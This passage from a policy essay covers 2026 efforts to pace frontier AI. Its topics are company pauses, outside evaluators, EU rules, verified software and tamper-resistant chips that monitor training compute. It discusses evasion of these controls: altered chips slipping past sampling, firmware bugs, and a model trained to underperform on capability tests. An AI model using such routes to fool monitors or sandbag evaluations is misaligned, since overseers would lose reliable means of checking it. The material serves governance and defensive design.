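365 / (n + w)

generations a year. When n is 120, a 14-day wait lowers the maximum from about 3.0 to 2.7, which is hardly noticeable. If AI help cut n to 10 days, the same wait would allow about 15 generations a year instead of 36.

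UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. If n is 10, a 90-day wait would allow fewer than four generations a year. The rule therefore restrains most when self-improvement is fastest, which makes it a well-designed speed limit. The disadvantage of obeying it alone also grows as self-improvement speeds up, because a rival without the rule could complete 36 generations in the time the careful company took for four. This may be why Anthropic began with 14 days, and UNN also cites competitive pressure as the reason.

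### Proposals to make pauses mutual

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's call for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberate pacing. The signatories did not specify when development should be slowed.

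Some people in the industry credited the letter for the summer pauses. Fortune quotes Roon, a popular commentator, who called the pauses a possible success for pacing but wanted the next one to come "proactively". The companies themselves attributed the pauses to incidents and test results, so the letter's effect is hard to separate from the effects of those events.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones,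 as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei conceded that the second is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to withhold from the market. He said pacing does not mean halting training, and he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That delay would come from slower progress, but it is about as long as the shortest halt in the gatekeeper plans.

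Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

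The two governments that could make a slowdown international, the United States and China, were hostile to the proposal. Alberto reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and keep an American monopoly.

Amodei's terms give this complaint some basis. He wants restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China to continue and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that expects to lose may keep racing even when the leader pauses. Such a state has less reason to accept an offer that also locks in the leader's advantage. Amodei could answer that his proposal would be worth adopting among American companies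 alone, but then how far China is behind would limit how long the slowdown could last.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this leaves unclear whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. The answer matters for interim enforcement because verification could persuade him only if he would favour such a pause.

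On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI, proposes raising the limits as safety measures improve and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own figures over time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". If several companies published such figures promptly, each could see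 roughly how fast the others were moving, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this can sustain a joint slowdown. A company could cheat by leaving its best model out of the figures, so somebody would still have to check them.

### What outside evaluators can check

METR began this kind of work at Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

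Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators see the evidence and pass on their conclusions.

An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate aim for a company that supports slowing down, but competitors then have to take METR's word for the conclusions. They may be less willing to do so because, as CNA reports, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

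The report was also about how much AI sped up research in October, so it could not show that Anthropic was keeping to a delay that started in November. METR's access would let it check such a delay in future if Anthropic agreed to include that in METR's work.

Even a perfect evaluator of this type can only report its findings. A bank supervisor works for an authority that can give the bank orders, but METR has to rely on others to act on what it publishes. thezvi doubts that audits and risk reports will have "teeth" and expects that a determined company could game them.

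### Which powers bind

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must also notify the Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap that MIRI proposes.

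These powers are strong against a company that wants European customers but much weaker against one that is still developing a model. The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, apart from a few duties such as the notification. A developer could use a dangerous model only inside its own data centres to design the next one, without offering it to anyone in Europe, and this is the case that matters most for a slowdown in training.

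Illinois and California have also passed laws. Illinois's audit law makes it harder for a developer to keep failures private, although an audit doesn't halt a training run. California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which suggests that a company might satisfy a regulator with one document while working from another.

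The White House accord on superintelligence, signed in September, is voluntary. Anthropic and the other signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company that broke its pledge would face embarrassment at most. The talks between the United States and China don't limit what either country builds.

Stronger federal powers exist only as proposals, such as the AI Kill Switch Act publicised by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Amodei outlines a broader law in his second essay. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. He would also set legal limits on the speed of self-improvement. Such a law would cover work inside a laboratory, which the European rules mostly don't. He wants it to be a minimum that states can exceed.

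Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a caution period in motor racing, when drivers have to slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that AI has no formal agreement of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without the assurance race drivers have that officials can penalise anyone who overtakes.

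### Weeks and years

The longest of these halts with a stated length is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. Covering the six-year gap in the earlier example would take 52 six-week delays in a row, and a gap of 15 years would take 130. This comparison overstates how much work the pauses stopped, since the companies' other work continued during most of them.

The length of a pause also changes a company's incentives. In 11 days a rival can't get far ahead, and the paused company's engineers know what they are fixing and can expect to restart soon. A company waiting for a gatekeeper would have to watch competitors advance for years without knowing whether the proofs would ever work. No company has yet had to maintain a pause under that pressure, so the events of 2026 are good evidence that companies will accept small losses for safety, but very little evidence about whether they will accept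 large ones.

Pacing might be easier to sustain than a halt, because companies could keep selling better models. But it would delay both the dangerous AI systems and the ones that are supposed to build the gatekeeper, and if it delayed them equally, the gap between them would stay the same. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore help the gatekeeper plans only if people used it for work that doesn't require better models, such as developing the modelling language and the specifications.

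## Adding verified hardware and software in stages

Some of the work that doesn't need better AI models could make a slowdown easier to enforce before the gatekeeper is finished. A verified firewall, or a chip that counts its own operations, is much smaller than a gatekeeper and could be ready years earlier. If each part helps a slowdown last until the next one is ready, the enforcement gap could close in steps, and a treaty wouldn't have to depend on inspections alone until the gatekeeper is finished.

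### What a sequence of stages needs

For this to work, each stage must hold for at least as long as the next one takes to build. A stage holds while it keeps enough developers to the limit, even as training gets cheaper and some people look for ways around it. Engineers can also start on the next stage early, so the condition is:

Time a stage holds ≥ time to build the next stage − head start

The first stage has to rest on ordinary enforcement, such as inspections, export controls and sanctions.

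The table uses invented numbers. As in the earlier example, dangerous AI becomes possible in year 2 and the gatekeeper is ready in year 8. Every stage before the gatekeeper holds for three years, and work on each new kind of chip control starts when the previous stage takes effect. Adding meters to existing chips takes two years in the first case and three and a half in the second, and the cases are otherwise the same.

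| Stage | Sequence that succeeds | Sequence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Years 2 to 5 | Years 2 to 5 |
| Meters added to existing chips | Years 4 to 7 | Years 5.5 to 8.5 |
| New chips with sealed controls (2.5 years to build) | Years 6.5 to 9.5 | Years 8 to 11 |
| Gatekeeper | From year 8 | From year 8 |

In the first case, each stage is working before the previous one stops. In the second, inspections stop working in year 5 and the meters arrive six months later. A developer could train a dangerous model in that gap. The later stages might also never arrive, because countries that had abandoned the agreement would have to rejoin before anyone could install them.

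Engineers could have prevented this failure by starting on the meters halfway through year 0. The work would still have taken three and a half years, but the meters would have been ready in year 4. Starting early costs some research money, but governments can pay for it before they agree on a limit.

### Software that resists attack

Verified software is the easiest stage to start with because engineers already know how to prove that programs have certain properties. The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods "the gold standard" for software that people must be able to rely on.

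In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA argued that software should favour the defender. The argument covers only "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist entirely of sending data to a machine. These attacks succeed when the attacker finds an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can describe all the acceptable behaviour and prove that the program never departs from it, no such input exists. Patching fixes only known bugs, so a better AI could still find others.

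Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years, and ARIA notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with program size.

AI may greatly lower the cost of writing verified software. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for each of which ordinary language models had to write a program and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing verified programs. The models started from a finished specification, so the benchmark doesn't measure the work of deciding what a program should do.

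Dalrymple's preferred first product, the verified firewall, is meant for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems' connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet, where far more people can attack them.

Other targets on ARIA's list would help the builders of a gatekeeper more directly:

- A verified runtime would confine an AI agent to the files, tools and network connections for which it holds explicit permission, even after an attacker has taken control of it.
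- A verified output path would send everything an AI produces through a fixed series of checks, with no way round them.
- A verified proof checker would accept only valid proofs, even when an AI searches for flaws in the checker itself.

The first two could help builders contain the untrusted AI that searches for plans and proofs, and the gatekeeper will need a sound proof checker in any case. The output path would resemble a very simple gatekeeper. Its proof would show that every output goes through the checks, but not that the checks catch everything harmful.

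A proof about one component depends on assumptions about the components around it. One of ARIA's examples is the controller that decides which devices on a private network may connect to which others. A proof about the controller would assume that the system issuing identities is trustworthy. If a bribed employee gave an attacker a valid identity, the controller would let the attacker in while still meeting its specification.

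Attackers can also target a lower layer. A compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program, and processors can leak secrets while running correct programs. ARIA leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical eavesdropping, and estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost.

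During a slowdown, this software could make it harder to steal a model from a laboratory or tamper with inspectors' cameras and chip registers. It would help inspections stay effective for longer, but it wouldn't show inspectors what a data centre's chips are doing.

### Firmware inside the chip

Firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, is central to a design that Dalrymple first proposed. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the design for ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, and they call such devices flexHEGs.

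Each AI chip would have a small second chip beside it, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all the data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip and some of its internal activity. The processor's firmware would determine what to record and, if governments wanted, what to block. One serious bug in the firmware could let developers evade a limit on every chip of that design, which is a good reason to verify the firmware.

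Verifying firmware requires a formal description of the processor that runs it, so this stage needs its own small world model. ARIA notes that manufacturers typically describe a processor's behaviour only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and that the ambiguities become apparent when two versions of the processor behave differently. Formally describing a simple processor should be far easier than modelling chemistry or people, because engineers designed the processor and can make it simpler.

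Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be open source so that every government can examine it. They suggest building on an existing design, either OpenTitan or Caliptra. They also propose that the processor block the AI chip unless the owner regularly installs updates, for example every three months. A country that rejected a stricter rule could then keep using its chips under the old rule for at most three months.

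Someone has to verify the new code in each update, and whoever can approve updates has power over every chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require signatures from several key states, or from a large majority of the participants.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes options ranging from new chip designs and retrofitted parts to changes in firmware or software alone. A firmware change could reach chips that companies already own, if those chips contain a suitable processor. But the owner could interfere with it more easily if there were no sealed enclosure.

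### Chips that report or limit their use

The full design puts the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor in one sealed enclosure. When the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key the device uses to sign its reports. It could also burn out microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single signed statement, for example that a training run used fewer than 10²⁴ FLOP. The statement need not reveal the exact number or anything about the model, so inspectors could learn whether a developer had kept to a cap without seeing its commercial or military secrets. This makes inspections easier to accept.

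These chips could report violations and leave governments to respond, or they could enforce the rule by halting any large training run that lacks a current licence. Enforcement could stop groups that don't fear punishment, provided they have no other chips. Such chips would be a more modest version of Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware, because a chip that only counts operations doesn't need a proof about every program it runs.

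A chip can apply a rule only to what it can detect in the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that looks for security flaws, whose computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A cap on training is therefore a much better first rule than a ban on misuse.

The chips would also govern only the AI that needs the most computation. Petrie and colleagues expect motivated groups to always find some chips outside the system, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for them.

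### Trusting the chip

The chips raise a smaller version of the same circular problem. They can't enforce a limit until governments trust the design, know that the factory followed it, and have the chips installed wherever dangerous training could happen. Meeting those conditions takes inspections and agreements, which the chips can't provide.

Petrie and colleagues avoid needing a gatekeeper AI at the outset by starting with crude devices. A modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras would protect the server, which would wipe its memory if someone broke in. Companies might choose to install such equipment because they already want to stop thieves from copying their models.

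In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues also expected American export controls to create demand. They pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework, whose security requirements covered some data centres abroad that ran controlled models. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework. Other American export controls on AI chips stayed in force, so the change weakened this source of demand but did not remove it. The other source they had counted on, the need for protection against theft, remains.

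In the next step of their sketch, once governments had decided to coordinate, perhaps because of a serious incident, they would use the existing devices to check each other's largest data centres, even though no foreign inspector had watched the chips being made. Petrie and colleagues accept that this system would "not be entirely trustworthy". Physical inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary spying would make up for some of its weaknesses while engineers developed a better design.

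Experts from rival countries would then review the design documents and source code, and take some chips apart to see whether they matched the documents. If 1% of chips had a hidden alteration, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one chip in a thousand had it, the chance would fall to about 26%. A state that needed only a few altered chips could therefore avoid detection if the sample were small, so inspectors would also have to watch the factories.

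A determined state could buy ordinary sealed chips and practise opening them until it learnt to do so without setting off the alarm, so independent teams need to try to break the design before anyone relies on it. The seals and cameras on the early devices give less protection, and mainly have to last until engineers can build something better.

Chips that companies already own are another difficulty. Gan's model of a pause assumes that each country's computing capacity doubles every six months. At that rate, if every new chip had a guarantee processor and nobody retired an old chip, the old chips would make up 25% of capacity after one year and about 6% after two. But if governments capped chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, and capacity grew by only 20% a year, old chips would still make up 69% after two years. A cap on production therefore makes it more important to retrofit or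 inspect old chips.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even after installation, a country with its own chip industry could leave gradually by making chips without the controls. The controls would still give other countries time to respond, because a new stock of chips takes time to build and inspectors at the factories could notice.

That time matters in their game-theoretic model of a chip-based agreement. The agreement is stable if three conditions hold:

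- A country that defects has at most a 75% chance of winning the race.
- Uncoordinated AI development brings at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.
- Countries value winning at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

As a rough calculation, let the existing balance be worth 1, and let losing and catastrophe both be worth 0. At these limits, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a country gains almost nothing by breaking the agreement. If slow detection raised the defector's chance of winning to 95%, as in Dalrymple's game, defecting would be worth about 1.28 and the agreement would fail.

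Petrie and colleagues thought a very secure version could take several years. They would keep inspections and intelligence work available because those could start sooner, and they acknowledge that rivals who trusted each other enough might never need the chips. So even under their plan, ordinary enforcement has to come first.

### Certificates exchanged between rivals

Exchanging certificates between rivals is the hardest of these stages because it depends on the others. Readers have little reason to trust a signed report if they doubt the chip that signed it, and Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists tying a proof to the right system among the programme's open challenges.

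Claims about how much computing a developer used are the simplest to verify, since chips can count operations. Rivals will also want to know what a model can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest tests that hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. Chips could run such tests regularly during training and stop training once the model passed a capability threshold.

A developer could get round the tests by training its model to do badly on them. Petrie and colleagues describe this as a very difficult open problem. Guarantee processors might show that no such training took place, but only by revealing more of the training details that the tests were meant to keep private. For the foreseeable future, a cap on computing power is probably the only limit that certificates could support well.

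Some uses of certificates could start small. A few sealed prototypes might be enough for two governments to test one model together, long before the chips were common. A leading country could also share benefits by placing its model on sealed chips in a rival country, which could use the model privately. The rival couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the leading country couldn't take it back.

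This arrangement could support an agreement before the chips enforce any limit. In Dalrymple's game, cooperation almost collapses if the loser of the race receives half as much as the winner. A country may doubt a promise to share, but it can rely more on a model already running on its own territory.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme comes closest to testing whether people will build the early stages. Its original goal was the gatekeeper, but it then moved most of its effort to tools and secure software.

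| Part of the programme | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | A modelling language and proof tools for gatekeepers | A broader toolkit for verifying software, hardware and other systems |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop the AI skills a gatekeeper needs | Cancelled in November 2025, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for fields such as energy networks and clinical trials | £22 million for eight projects on proving software and hardware secure |

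ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the machine-learning part. Dalrymple hadn't realised that ARIA could still stop so close to the deadline until its chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. The £18 million was nearly a third of the programme's budget. ARIA stopped because it expected general AI models to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

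ARIA's reason for changing the applications was more damaging to the original idea. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service. It later wrote that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper can offer a safer service, but it can't control people who already have dangerous AI from elsewhere. ARIA dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems, though the existing projects will be completed.

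Dalrymple had become an adviser and Ammann had taken over as director by the time the May 2026 thesis made society's resilience the aim. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its tools are meant to remain available for others to build on.

ARIA first offered £20 million for the security work, to be split among three to six teams of builders and one independent team of attackers. It later funded eight projects with £22 million. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the original schedule, each eight-week cycle gives builders six weeks to build and verify something and attackers one week to try to break it. The last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. About eight cycles fit before the work ends in November 2027.

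ARIA asks for targets that form a "tractability ladder", in which each early product is useful by itself and helps the team build the next. This closely resembles a staged route to a gatekeeper, but the ladder currently stops well short of one. The same tools could support a gatekeeper later if somebody funds the remaining work.

The projects have no published results yet. ARIA planned to start the first ones on 1 September 2026, so the first cycle would have ended in late October, but its November programme page listed no proofs or attacks. The page did describe early steps towards a certified application in an older project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. The best evidence that verified software withstands attack still comes from DARPA's earlier project.

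ARIA still accepts applications from builders and plans to review them every quarter. If the first cycles produce good results, it could fund more teams, though each would have less time left.

The toolkit could also speed up the AI systems the plans are meant to slow down. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that frontier companies are eager for difficult new training tasks and that ARIA's open-source tools could provide them. Models trained this way should write better proofs, but they might also get better at reasoning about code in general, including finding flaws to attack. If so, the toolkit would speed up the arrival of both the AI that builds the gatekeeper and dangerous AI, and nobody yet knows which effect would be larger.

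### Protection without restraint

Verified defences protect the people who install them but don't stop a developer elsewhere from training a dangerous model. If this objection is right, ARIA's projects may be worthwhile but don't contribute to interim enforcement.

Supporters can reply that better defence lowers the amount of restraint people need. An AI that could shut down today's power grids might fail against hardened ones, which would postpone the date when AI of that capability becomes dangerous. But there is more than one route to catastrophe, and the enforcement gap starts at the earliest of their dates:

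D = min(D_cyber, D_bio, D_other)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI could cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks in year 2, through biology in year 4 and by other means in year 5, and that a gatekeeper is due in year 8. If hardened software postpones the danger from cyberattacks to year 6, the gap starts in year 4 instead of year 2 and shrinks from six years to four. Even stronger software would not shorten the gap further, because the biological danger would still begin in year 4.

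Software is a sensible place to start if cyberattacks are the earliest danger, and some evidence suggests they are. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Britain responded to the wider risks partly by funding AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Those tools can help now, and proofs could eventually remove whole classes of flaw.

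The speed of installation would limit the benefit. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter about the funding call, ARIA asks whether formal methods are ready for a "Y2K-scale effort" to harden critical systems. Before the year 2000, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits. Each organisation could fix its own systems without waiting for a treaty, and everyone knew the deadline. Organisations can also harden their systems against AI without a treaty, but they don't have a known deadline. Many of the most important systems also run old code that operators can't easily take offline, so ARIA favours components that fit into existing systems.

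A slowdown and better defence can help each other. If the strongest available AI stays at about the same level for three years, attackers gain little new ability, while defenders have time to install verified components. Each year of restraint makes the next safer, as long as defenders install these components faster than attackers find weaknesses in the lower layers.

Better defences can also make it harder to agree on restraint. If defences cut the accident risk in Dalrymple's game from 50% to 30%, any given race would be safer, but the players would no longer have their own reason to hold back, which they lose when the risk falls below about 34%. A 30% chance of catastrophe is still far too high, so governments would need stronger enforcement than before.

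Protecting the laboratories' own models against theft avoids most of this problem. It does little to reduce the chance that a developer loses control of its own AI, so the developer still has reason to be cautious. It also prevents others from getting a dangerous model by stealing it.
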